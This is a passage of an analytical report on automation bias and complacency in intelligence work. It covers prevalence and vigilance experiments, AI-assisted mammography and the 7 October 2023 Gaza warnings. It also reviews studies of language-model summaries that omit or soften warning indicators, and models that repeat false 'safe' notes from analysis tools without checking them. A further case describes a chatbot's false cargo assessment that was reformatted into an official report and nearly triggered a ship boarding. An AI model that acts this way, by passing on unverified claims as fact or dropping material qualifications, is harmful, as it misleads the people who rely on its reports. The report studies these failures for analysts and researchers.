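
A good surveillance tool makes the problem worse for anyone who reviews the images it leaves unmarked, because so few of them show activity. In the earlier example, only 1 in 942 unmarked images did, about a tenth of the lowest prevalence in the 2005 experiment.

### Wandering minds

A person bored by a long run of empty images may miss a target while their mind wanders. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays each for a T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and in 50% for the others. After a quarter of the searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task or something else.

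People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses wandering accounted for nearly all of the low-prevalence effect. Dewis and colleagues concluded that rarity probably also has some direct effect, because models that included one fitted almost as well as those that did not. The experiment did not control whose minds wandered, so it cannot prove that wandering caused the lower accuracy. People who sensed that a search had gone badly might also have been more willing to admit that their minds had wandered.

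Mind wandering made people slower on displays without a T, whereas people usually search such displays faster when targets are rare. An agency that logs how long its analysts keep each image open would therefore catch hasty searches but might mistake mind wandering for careful searching.

### Readers who expect cancer, and an AI that does not

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, combined a change in prevalence with AI support. They took mammograms of 758 women from a Swedish screening programme, half of whom had cancer, and compared the original screening decisions with those of three radiologists. The radiologists, who did not know how common cancer was in the set, read it first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The system's developers had not designed it for a set with so much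 cancer, and its threshold matched the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

| Reading | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues attribute the jump from 61% to 81% to radiologists gradually sensing that cancer was common and becoming more willing to report it. If that works in reverse, people who read only the images that a tool has marked as safe will become more reluctant to report anything.

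However, prevalence cannot explain the whole difference. By the formulas for d' and c given earlier, if the study radiologists had only lowered their criterion, they would have found 81% of the cancers while clearing about 94% of the healthy women, but they cleared only 67%. Their task was probably harder because, unlike the original readers, they had no earlier mammograms, biopsy histories or reports of symptoms to consult.

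The comparison with and without AI is better controlled, since the same people read the same images. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed. Individual readers withdrew 168 suspicions and added only six, and 57 of the withdrawn suspicions were cancers. They mostly withdrew suspicions about doubtful cases, and seldom about ones that they had already rated as probably malignant.

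The AI also helped the readers. Their overall d' rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 because they cleared many more healthy women. Their c rose from −0.2 to 0.2, which moved them towards the AI's caution about reporting cancer, a caution calibrated for rare disease. Average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds, though the AI session always came second, so practice may explain some of the reduction. An imagery tool tuned for peacetime could similarly make analysts more cautious about reporting threats just as an adversary begins to mobilise.

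### Steady tools and competing tasks

Complacency experiments, unlike those on vigilance and prevalence, require an automated tool. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the founding experiment. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

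After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught far fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. When monitoring was their only task, the difference disappeared and both groups caught failures very efficiently. Boredom and fatigue don't explain this well, because only watching gauges should have been duller. More likely, people with other work to do stopped attending to a routine whose behaviour never changed.

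An analyst's competing work might be writing reports, answering commanders' requests and checking the images the tool has marked. Sandia's participants had no second task, so this kind of complacency cannot be the main reason they overlooked unmarked Ts.

### How a quiet run could feed on itself

The earlier figures show how a run of correct "no activity" reports might make an analyst less vigilant. Suppose the analyst opens 50 unmarked images every shift, 1 in 942 contains a target, and the analyst recognises 70% of the targets on the screen. The analyst will find one target every 27 shifts on average, and has an almost even chance of finding none in the first 20.

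By then the checks look like a waste of time, particularly when other work is waiting, and the analyst might cut them to ten a shift. This is how complacency develops, and it also slows down learning about the tool. If camouflage later reduces the tool's sensitivity to 50%, so that 1 unmarked image in 189 contains a target, ten checks a shift will again find one target about every 27 shifts. The analyst will therefore notice no change, even though unmarked images are now five times as likely to contain a target.

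Meanwhile, nearly all the images that the analyst does open are empty, so a vague shape under some trees seems less and less worth reporting. Raising the threshold for reporting is partly justified, because the tool's silence is some evidence that nothing is there, but it also lowers the 70% used in the calculation. On a live feed, the threshold would rise further within each shift as the analyst spent more time on watch. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which people grew more cautious as the session went on, and more so when signals were less common.

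Rare signals also make for poorer practice. In several experiments described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who first trained with frequent signals did better in later sessions than people who had trained with rare ones, whether signals in those later sessions were frequent or rare. An analyst who joins a team after the tool arrives may never have had similar training, because the tool finds the easy targets first.

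Feedback could correct this decline in vigilance, but analysts seldom get any when they miss a launcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes in the laboratory and that only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection of rare targets, though it also increased false alarms.

No experiment has followed working analysts through this whole sequence. Each step has some support, but from studies of different people doing different tasks, mostly for an hour or two.

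### Months of work beside an AI

Longer studies of people working with AI are scarce, and the best known comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors continued to do some examinations without it. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

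All 19 doctors were experienced, so the fall is worrying. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the patients or the workload may have changed along with the software. The study also measured what doctors did with the software off, as it would be for a surveillance team during an outage. It is only indirect evidence that people who have got used to help search unmarked images less well on an ordinary shift.

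### When checking less is the right choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to how researchers diagnosed complacency. They argued that people are complacent only if they check a tool less often than the optimal rate. Someone with several things to monitor cannot watch them all continuously, so it makes sense to check a dependable tool less often than an erratic one. Even someone who checks at the optimal rate will miss some failures.

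A simple model shows what that rate depends on. Suppose that a camera feed fails without warning λ times an hour, that a check costs k, and that each hour of unnoticed failure costs L. If the analyst checks every T hours, an average failure lasts T/2 hours before anyone notices, so the cost per hour is

k ÷ T + λ × L × T ÷ 2

and the interval that makes this cost lowest is

T\* = √(2k ÷ λL)

If a check takes one minute, the feed fails once in 100 hours, and an hour of blindness is as bad as losing 30 minutes of the analyst's time, the analyst should check about every two hours and 35 minutes. If an upgrade makes the feed fail only once in 400 hours, the best interval doubles, and an observer could easily mistake the less frequent checks for complacency. Even an analyst who followed the first schedule correctly would be blind for an average of 78 minutes each time the feed failed.

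But if an hour of blindness does 100 times as much harm, the original feed needs a check about every 15 minutes. A supervisor who says an analyst checks too rarely is therefore making a claim about L, the harm per hour of blindness, and should state it.

By this test, the 1993 experiment shows less than its title suggests, because Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from missed failures, and an optimal monitor misses some too. But their design does count against this objection, because some people in the constant condition had a routine that was always unreliable, which gave them more reason to check than people whose routine was unreliable only half the time. If people had checked sensibly, we would not expect the constant condition as a whole to do so much worse.

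*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned costs to people's monitoring in a similar flight simulation. It calculated that the best checking strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But their efficiency improved over time, when growing complacency should have reduced it. On this evidence, steady automation can lead to worse monitoring, but it is doubtful that monitoring keeps getting worse the longer the automation works.

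### One cause or several

Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people who monitor automation and automation bias in people who receive its advice. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single theory in which both are overlapping results of how people allocate attention. How much attention a person gives the raw data depends on the tool's record, the workload and the person's own attitudes. When neglecting the data has no visible consequences, the person concludes that doing so is safe and neglects the data a little more next time.

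This explains well why an analyst might leave 470 images unopened, and the learning loop resembles the quiet run described above. It is less convincing as an explanation of errors on images that people do open. The Nottingham readers detected far fewer of the unmarked cancers, although their eye movements on them hardly changed. Parasuraman and Manzey can reply that a person may look at something without fully taking it in. That may be true, but researchers would then need a way to detect inattention other than eye movements before using it to explain an error.

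### The Gaza border on 7 October 2023

On the morning of 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas broke through Israel's barrier with Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Commentators often cite the attack as an example of too much trust in technology, and the public record supports part of that view.

Three days after the attack, the New York Times reported, based on interviews with senior Israeli security officials, that commanders had relied on cameras, sensors and remotely operated machine guns to hold the border. The military had moved soldiers away from the border, partly because it believed the system made them less necessary there. Senior officers made this staffing decision well before the attack, and no watchkeeper could have made up for it by monitoring a screen more closely.

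The equipment then stopped working because Hamas attacked it. According to the same report, drones struck the cellular towers that carried the system's signals, so soldiers in the control rooms received no alarms and could not see video of the breaches. Like the cloud-covered images discussed earlier, a screen without a signal provides no evidence about the fence.

People had also given warnings. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas attack plan of about 40 pages more than a year in advance. The plan called for drones to attack the cameras and automated guns. In July 2023, an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The BBC reported in January 2024 that young women who watched the border cameras had told their superiors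 that fighters were rehearsing raids. These soldiers noticed and reported the indicators despite long, monotonous surveillance work, so the vigilance decrement cannot explain why the warnings failed.

Official inquiries put more weight on what senior officers already believed. The Israeli military's investigation, presented in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had misread Hamas's intentions and underestimated its abilities. The Associated Press reported that the military had planned for an incursion at no more than eight points, while Hamas had prepared over 60 routes. Hours before the attack, fighters switched their phones to the Israeli network, but officers did not change their assessment enough to put the border on full alert. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, concluded in March 2025 that it had received versions of the attack plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not treated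 the plan as a real threat.

None of these accounts describes an AI tool that reported no activity and misled the person watching it. The closest match to complacency is a decision to stop using a source. The New York Times reported in late October 2023 that Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios about a year earlier because it considered the work a waste of effort. Moray and Inagaki would ask how much effort the listening took and what it could have prevented. The effort was probably small compared with the value of even a slight chance of earlier warning, but the officers who stopped it saw little value in the radios because they believed that Hamas did not want a war.

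## Indicators left out of language-model summaries

The soldiers who watched the Gaza border cameras passed their warnings to their superiors, who discounted them. A language model that condenses reports can leave out a warning so that it never reaches a superior.

In the earlier example, one of 40 field reports notes that a garrison has cancelled all leave. Suppose an analyst asks a language model for a one-page summary, and the summary covers road repairs, a visiting delegation and a fuel delivery but doesn't mention leave. The analyst will probably assume that leave is normal, because a summary of a garrison's week ought to report that leave was cancelled. The omission works as an unstated negative finding.

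Bayes' rule gives the probability that an indicator was in the source material when the summary doesn't mention it. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that the source material contains a report of cancelled leave at 30%, and the model keeps such details 90% of the time. If the summary doesn't mention leave, the chance falls to about 4%. If the model keeps only half of such details, it falls to about 18%. The summary looks the same in both cases, and analysts rarely know how often their model keeps such details.

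### Three ways to lose an indicator

A summary may omit a report because the model never received it. When a collection is too large to process whole, software usually searches it for passages that resemble the analyst's question and passes only the best matches to the model. A question about preparations for an attack will match reports about tanks and ammunition better than a clerk's note about leave. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) catalogues errors that experts found in answers about scholarly papers, such as leaving out one or more papers entirely.

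Even when a report reaches the model, the model can leave it out of the summary. Some loss is unavoidable, and the instructions partly determine what is lost. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, tested AI summaries of security incidents at Google. Their prompt asked for two or three sentences without technical words, code or dates, which excludes many of the details that show how serious an incident was. A detail's position in the text may also matter. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a December 2025 study in which researchers found that six language models relied too much on the beginning of a text.

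Lost qualifications are a particular danger in surveillance. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that every statement in a summary can be accurate even though the summary omits a condition or qualification that the meaning depends on. A patrol might report that it saw no vehicles on a road, but that fog hid the northern half. If the model leaves out the fog, the summary's negative finding is stronger than the patrol's.

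The third way is weaker wording. "All leave cancelled from Friday" might become "changes to leave arrangements". The indicator is still in the summary, but the analyst no longer has a reason to stop at it. In the study that Live Science describes, the models changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of cases. Seventy people then read either original reviews or AI summaries, and 84% of those who read summaries said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the originals. The study measured persuasion in a low-stakes choice and did not count which details readers missed. Rewording can also make a weak report sound firmer, for instance by dropping "unconfirmed", and so help create a false threat.

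### Five indicators, each kept nine times out of ten

Warning of an attack usually depends on several indicators together. Suppose five reports each contain one: cancelled leave, extra blood at a field hospital, fuel trucks moving forward, a sudden drop in radio traffic and a closed road. Each indicator has a 0.9 probability of being recognisable in the summary. If the losses are independent, all five will be recognisable in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of summaries.

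| Indicators left in the summary | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| All five | 59% |
| Four | 33% |
| Three or fewer | 8% |

The effect depends on how analysts use the indicators. A team that raises the alarm at four out of five would still do so 92% of the time. A team that watches for changes could have more trouble, because if last week's summary contained five indicators and this week's contains four, the team might conclude that tension is easing when the model has only left one out.

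If retrieval, condensing and rewording each carry the same risk, each step has to preserve an indicator about 96.5% of the time for 90% of indicators to survive all three. If a model then condenses the daily summaries into a weekly one and again keeps 90%, all five indicators survive in only 35% of cases.

In practice, omissions are unlikely to be independent. If all five indicators were in one report, a search that missed that report would omit all of them. Each indicator would still have a 0.9 chance of appearing in the summary, but 90% of summaries would contain all five and 10% would contain none. Complete summaries would be more common than if omissions were independent, though a summary with no indicators would be much weaker evidence that none existed.

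Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that an adversary is preparing an attack, that preparation always produces five indicators that never appear otherwise, and that a summary has a 1 in 10 chance of omitting each one. After a summary that mentions none of them, the chance that the adversary is preparing an attack would be about 1 in 10 million if the omissions were independent, and about 1 in 1,000 if the summary always omitted either all five or none. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the danger by a factor of 10,000.

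### Why checking uses up the time saved

An analyst can check a statement in a summary against its source report, but an omission leaves no statement to check. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study of hospital summaries, explains that finding omissions requires going through the whole record, deciding which facts matter and seeing whether the summary covers them. The hospital stays in the study's data averaged about 580 sentences of notes.

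Reading all 40 field reports would take 80 minutes, at two minutes each. If the summary has ten statements with references, checking those might take ten minutes. Checking for omissions requires reading all 40 reports, and an analyst who has done that no longer needs the summary. Reading eight reports at random would take only 16 minutes, but the chance of finding the report about leave would be just one in five.

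Software could make the comparison instead, but current methods have serious limits. Karkehabadi and colleagues built 80 pairs of summaries that were identical except that one lacked a particular fact. They measured how often an automatic checker rated a summary with an omission as more suspicious than one without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best existing approach they tried scored 0.64.

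Their own method alters a fact in the source, for example from three quarters to two thirds, and measures how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should fall further if the summary includes the fact than if it omits it. The method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 with four models, but part of the signal came from changes in wording rather than meaning. Correcting for this lowered the score to between 0.59 and 0.62.

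The test used fairly small models, so larger ones might do better. A more basic problem is that someone has to tell the checker which fact to look for, and an analyst who already knew to look for cancelled leave could simply search the reports for it.

Lin and colleagues avoid this by training a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences a doctor would include in a summary. Their system then flags the highest-ranked sentences that an AI summary does not cover. Past summaries are probably a good guide to what matters in medicine. In intelligence, however, the indicator that matters most may be one that no earlier summary contained, and a system trained this way could rank it too low to flag. The summary and the system checking it would then both omit the indicator, which would mislead the analyst.

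### How often models leave things out

Medicine has some of the best measurements, because clinicians can compare a summary with the patient's record. Lin and colleagues cite two evaluations in which clinicians reviewed the summaries manually. Kahl and colleagues (2026) examined 147 AI summaries of patients' charts, and Williams and colleagues (2025) examined summaries of emergency department visits. The table shows both evaluations alongside Lin and colleagues' own count and the results from Google.

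| Material | Model | Omissions | Wrong or invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient charts (Kahl and colleagues) | AI chart summariser | 46 in 147 summaries | 5 in 147 summaries |
| Emergency visits (Williams and colleagues) | GPT-4 | In 47% of summaries | In 42% of summaries |
| Hospital stays (Lin and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 per summary | Not counted |
| Security incidents (Kramer and colleagues) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Cited in 35% of comparisons | Cited in 42% of comparisons |

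Kahl and colleagues' reviewers found about one omission for every three summaries, whereas Lin and colleagues' reviewers found 5.6 per summary, 18 times as many. The records and models differed, but the review methods probably explain much of the difference. Lin and colleagues showed two doctors the ten likeliest omissions their system had identified for each patient, each beside the original sentence. They counted an omission if either doctor confirmed it, so the 5.6 may include details that the other doctor thought unimportant. Reviewers who have to spot omissions unaided will presumably find fewer, so a low omission rate may partly reflect how hard omissions are to see.

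Developers have released newer models than those in the table, so current rates may be lower. None of these figures come from intelligence reports, which, unlike hospital notes, may rely on some sources who are lying.

### Security analysts who read the record first

Researchers could test this directly by planting indicators in a set of reports, leaving some out of the summary, and comparing how many of the omitted indicators analysts found with and without the summary. Nobody appears to have published such a test with intelligence analysts. The Google study comes close in some respects, because its participants were professionals and its incidents were real.

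Kramer and colleagues recruited 18 Google security analysts, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience. They chose 50 closed cases of phishing, malware, exposed passwords and similar incidents, and had Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise the investigation record of each. Fifteen analysts then read the records and made 211 comparisons between an AI summary and the one a colleague had written at the time. They preferred the colleague's summary in 61% of comparisons. They complained that the AI summary was missing details in 73 comparisons (35%), and in 62% of the comparisons about malware.

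Several analysts judged each summary, so the 35% is not a share of summaries. The figure also depends on what analysts chose to mention when explaining their preferences, since they had no checklist of details to look for. Human summaries had omissions too. In 87 comparisons, analysts credited the AI summary with useful details, many of which the human summary lacked.

One of the omissions from the AI summary was the negative finding that investigators had seen no sign of anyone using an exposed key. Without it, a reader could easily have thought the incident more serious than it was, so omissions do not always lead readers to underestimate an incident.

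In a second experiment, analysts edited AI drafts of some summaries and wrote others from scratch. They reported adding at least a moderate amount of detail to 32 of 75 drafts and none to 17. It is impossible to tell from the study whether those 17 were complete or the analysts overlooked what was missing. Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance. Kramer and colleagues suggest that analysts may have spent most of their time reading the record in both cases, as would be expected if checking a draft against the sources uses up the time saved.

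Two further analysts preferred the edited AI drafts to the original human summaries in 77% of 150 comparisons, so an AI draft can evidently help someone who has read the record. The study offers little reassurance for intelligence analysts, who often ask for a summary because they have not read the reports. It measured preferences, time and the changes people said they had made, but not how many omissions they failed to notice.

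### Soldiers with half an hour and 50 articles

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 serving soldiers studying at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich. Each had 30 minutes to answer questions about the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria, using 50 news articles, too many to read in that time. Only about a third of the articles were directly useful. Fourteen participants had an AI tool that could answer questions, summarise articles and label names and places. The other 15 had a keyword search and saw the opening words of each paragraph in place of a summary.

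The researchers scored the answers against those of seven experienced military analysts, who had taken almost four hours on average. The group with AI scored higher overall, and its probability estimates were closer to the experts'. It did better on several sets of factual questions, such as how many people were injured, but not clearly better on questions that called for an argument.

These scores measure agreement with experts. They partly capture missed content, because participants lost points for overlooking a fact, but the researchers did not record whether the summary had left that fact out. They also tested the three AI functions only together. The experiment therefore cannot give an omission rate. It does support using such tools under time pressure, because participants with the AI tool ended up better informed than those without it, even if the summaries left facts out.

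The tool shortened articles to between a third and a half of their original length, mainly by cutting parts of sentences. Nitzl and colleagues preferred this to free rewording, which had added too much outside information from the model's training. Cutting makes invention less likely, but it removes content and so can encourage errors of omission. Participants rated the summaries 4.2 out of 5 for suitability, although a reader who sees only the shortened text cannot judge what the cuts removed.

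Two questions were traps. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the correct answer was none. The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and "nothing" was an acceptable answer. The AI search got both wrong. Nitzl and colleagues explain that the model always finds some passage that could answer the question. This error is the opposite of an omission, but it can also hide a gap in the evidence, because an analyst who gets an answer has no reason to suspect that the files lack one.

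### Classified passages marked as unclassified

Sandia's experiments on document review did measure missed content, because the researchers knew which texts contained classified information. In the first experiment, Stites and colleagues gave 14 trained reviewers 24 excerpts of about ten lines each. Half the excerpts came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none.

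One machine learning tool listed key terms and highlighted them in the text. When it wrongly labelled a classified excerpt as unclassified, reviewers' success in detecting classified information fell by 25% compared with working without a suggestion. This is a relative fall, and it cannot be converted into the omission effect defined earlier because Sandia withheld the underlying rates for security reasons. When a second, rule-based tool gave the same wrong label without any highlighting, reviewers' success did not fall significantly.

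The researchers conclude that the extra information made reviewers more likely to accept the error. This is plausible because highlighted terms suggest that the tool has examined the text closely. But the two tools differed in other ways, and the design implies that each reviewer saw only about two classified excerpts with each kind of wrong label.

In the second experiment, seven reviewers read complete documents of up to 113 pages. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut their time by 42%. Wrong suggestions had no clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because reviewers could now consult an interactive guide to the classification rules. As described earlier, reviewers in this experiment were more confident when they complied with a wrong label. With seven people and at most two wrong suggestions each, the researchers did not test this difference in confidence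 for statistical significance.

These reviewers had the full text and an explicit label they could dispute, and a reader of a summary has neither. But an intelligence analyst often has other sources that might reveal the missing fact, whereas the reviewers judged each document in isolation.

### What practitioners argue

Two essays published in 2026 in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal, describe a slower harm that none of these experiments could detect. In the September issue, *Judgment Under Tempo*, by Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward work that is fast and easy to read, which over time makes it harder for analysts to reach a deeper understanding or to hold back when the evidence is thin. Edmondson adds that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors.

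An essay on generative AI in the June issue argues that a model influences analysis early, when analysts are still framing a problem, and that its confident prose leads them to give its output too much weight. It also warns that models may steer analysts towards mainstream interpretations, and that junior analysts may lose the exchanges with mentors through which they learn judgment. If models do favour the mainstream interpretation, their summaries are most likely to omit details that do not fit it, and a surprise attack is likely to produce some of those details.

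Both essays offer informed arguments rather than measurements. Edmondson's point about delayed errors is especially hard to test, because analysts might see no mistakes whether the theory is right or there is no problem. One analyst in the Google study said that writing a summary forced them to step back and check that the investigation had followed every lead, a benefit that automation could remove. This is only one analyst's comment, but an agency could test the idea by comparing how many unfinished leads analysts notice when they write a summary and when they edit one.

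### Models that trust other tools

Language models can also read the output of other software, as they do in Maven with computer-vision detections. Such a model, like an analyst, has to decide how far to trust a report that nothing is wrong. In *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), Liu and Gao tested this on computer code, where they could know for certain whether each report was true.

Liu and Gao asked language models to decide whether short pieces of code contained a security flaw. Each piece had two versions, one with the flaw and one with it repaired. The models also received notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms that an existing check was missing. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same lines of code to separate the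 effect of the falsehood from the effect of having notes at all.

The models deferred more to false assurances of safety than to false alarms. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws with true notes and 64% with false assurances. False assurances also significantly lowered detection in four of the seven models tested later, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. They improved deepseek-chat's accuracy on the repaired versions, of which it correctly cleared 79% with a false alarm and 67% with true notes.

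Accuracy alone can mislead here, because a model that already calls almost everything flawed can't shift much further in response to a false alarm. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved a model's verdicts towards the note's claim. In the seven later models, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by an average of 11 points, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by an average of 6. The difference between the two effects, calculated from unrounded figures, averaged 16 points, with a plausible range of 10 to 24.

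The models' written answers suggest why. A model usually looked for and found a check that it was told was missing, but it tended to repeat an assurance without checking it. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. But when the researchers asked it separately to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could recognise most false assurances but seldom checked them unless asked. In Sandia's letter search, people likewise caught false alarms more often than misses.

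The size of the effect varied. False assurances lowered the scores of deepseek-chat and Alibaba's qwen-plus by about 8 points each across all the code in Liu and Gao's tests. Kimi-k2.6 called most of the code flawed whatever the notes contained. All 11 configurations came from Chinese developers and ran with reasoning off or set low, so the strongest current models might check more. The false assurances were also explicit statements, and how models treat another tool's silence remains untested.

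If the pattern extends to imagery, a language model that receives "no activity detected" from a vision tool may repeat it in a summary as an established fact. The analyst would then see two tools apparently agreeing that a valley is empty, although only one of them processed the image.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step and listing the refuted ones as contradicted by the code worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for qwen-plus was 6 points, which could be due to chance. In an earlier trial with deepseek-chat, listing the refuted notes as wrong raised detection by 13 points, compared with 6 points for removing them without comment.

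## False threats and why analysts accept them

A language model that repeats another tool's false assurance can hide a real threat. AI tools also report threats that do not exist, and an analyst who accepts one of these reports makes a commission error. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report written with AI nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship.

### The Chinese ship

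CNN revealed the episode on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot concluded from a mix of public information and classified signals intelligence that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to put this conclusion into the format of a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.

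US forces began to prepare an interception. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN article in which two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of them and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

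Accounts differ on who caught the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at the command, but CNN credits officials who examined the analyst's report. CNN's version is better evidence because The Jerusalem Post was only summarising it.

All of this rests on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The published accounts leave out the ship's name, the chatbot's name, the analyst's exact question and what made officials look again, so it is unclear whether a routine check caught the error or someone happened to be suspicious. The claim that the report almost started a war is one person's judgment of what China would have done.

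The most important missing detail is why the analyst asked about this ship. Suppose 1 ship in 100,000 carries nuclear weapons components, and a chatbot recognises every such cargo but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless manifests. If the analyst ran ordinary manifests through the chatbot, only about 1% of its nuclear reports would be true. If other intelligence had already raised the chance that this ship carried such components to 1 in 100, the same report would have about a 91% chance of being true. Believing the chatbot would be foolish in the first case and fairly sensible in the second, although even a 9% chance of error is high when deciding whether to board another nuclear power's ship.

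### How invented content gains authority

Language models generate text that is likely to follow the text they have received, and a false statement can be as likely as a true one. Users call such falsehoods hallucinations. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, give the example of a model that cites a nonexistent article and attributes it to a real author or journal. The citation looks right because the model has reproduced the standard form, so a reader has to search for the article to discover that it does not exist.

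CNN's account does not establish that the chatbot invented the cargo in this sense. It may have misread a technical term on the manifest, matched the ship to the wrong company, or inferred too much from an ambiguous intercept. Each error would call for a different check. A reader could check a misread term against the manifest in a minute, but would need access to the intercept to check an inference from it. Combining public and secret material in a single answer makes checking harder, because the reader must first work out which source each statement came from.

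The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. Most officers would treat an answer with some caution if they could see it came from a chatbot. Once the analyst had put the answer into the standard format, it looked like every other intelligence report, and Schuler suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis seem conventional. Readers normally take that format as a sign that a trained person has weighed the sources. Officials apparently learned only at the last moment that AI had played a part. Until then, they had no particular reason to suspect an AI error, and the lack of any label on the report suggested that it had been written in the usual way.

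The analyst showed automation bias, in the sense Jovchevski and colleagues use, only if evidence against the chatbot's answer was available. It probably was, because officials exposed the error by going back to the underlying intelligence. If the analyst could have read the same material and did not, this was the weak form of the bias. If the analyst lacked access to it, or had only minutes to produce the report, the command's procedures deserve more of the blame. According to CNN, different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools under different safety rules, with no common standard for verifying their output.

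### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was eating a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert, the gun detection software running on the school's cameras, reported a gun. Armed police made the student kneel, handcuffed and searched him, and found no weapon. Nine months earlier, the same software had raised no alert for the shooter at Antioch High School.

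Several people had checked the alert before the police came. Omnilert told the BBC that its review team had looked at the image, verified what seemed to be a firearm and sent the image to the school district's safety team within seconds. In a letter to families, the school's principal wrote that the district's team had quickly reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. According to CNN, the principal had not realised that the alert had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.

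The district's reviewers therefore made the right decision, but it had no effect on what happened next. The company's reviewers are harder to judge. They accepted a false alarm, but a service that looks for guns in schools may reasonably pass on any doubtful image and let the district decide. The student said he had been holding the bag with both hands and one finger out. In a still image, even a careful person could find that hard to tell from someone holding a gun.

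The principal's mistake was missing the cancellation, not misjudging the image. An alert requires immediate action, but a cancellation requires none, so it is easy to miss. More reviewers would not have helped. The school needed either a rule that nobody calls the police until the district's team has confirmed the alert, or a cancellation that interrupts people as forcefully as the alert did. The rule would delay the police response in a real shooting.

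Omnilert said that the process had functioned as intended, and the district's superintendent also defended the software. They have a point, since the software is supposed to report possible guns and let people decide. But that makes the human check part of the system, and on this occasion the system as a whole sent armed officers to search a teenager who had a snack rather than a gun.

### The school in Minab

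On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles struck Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report that KEYT carried.

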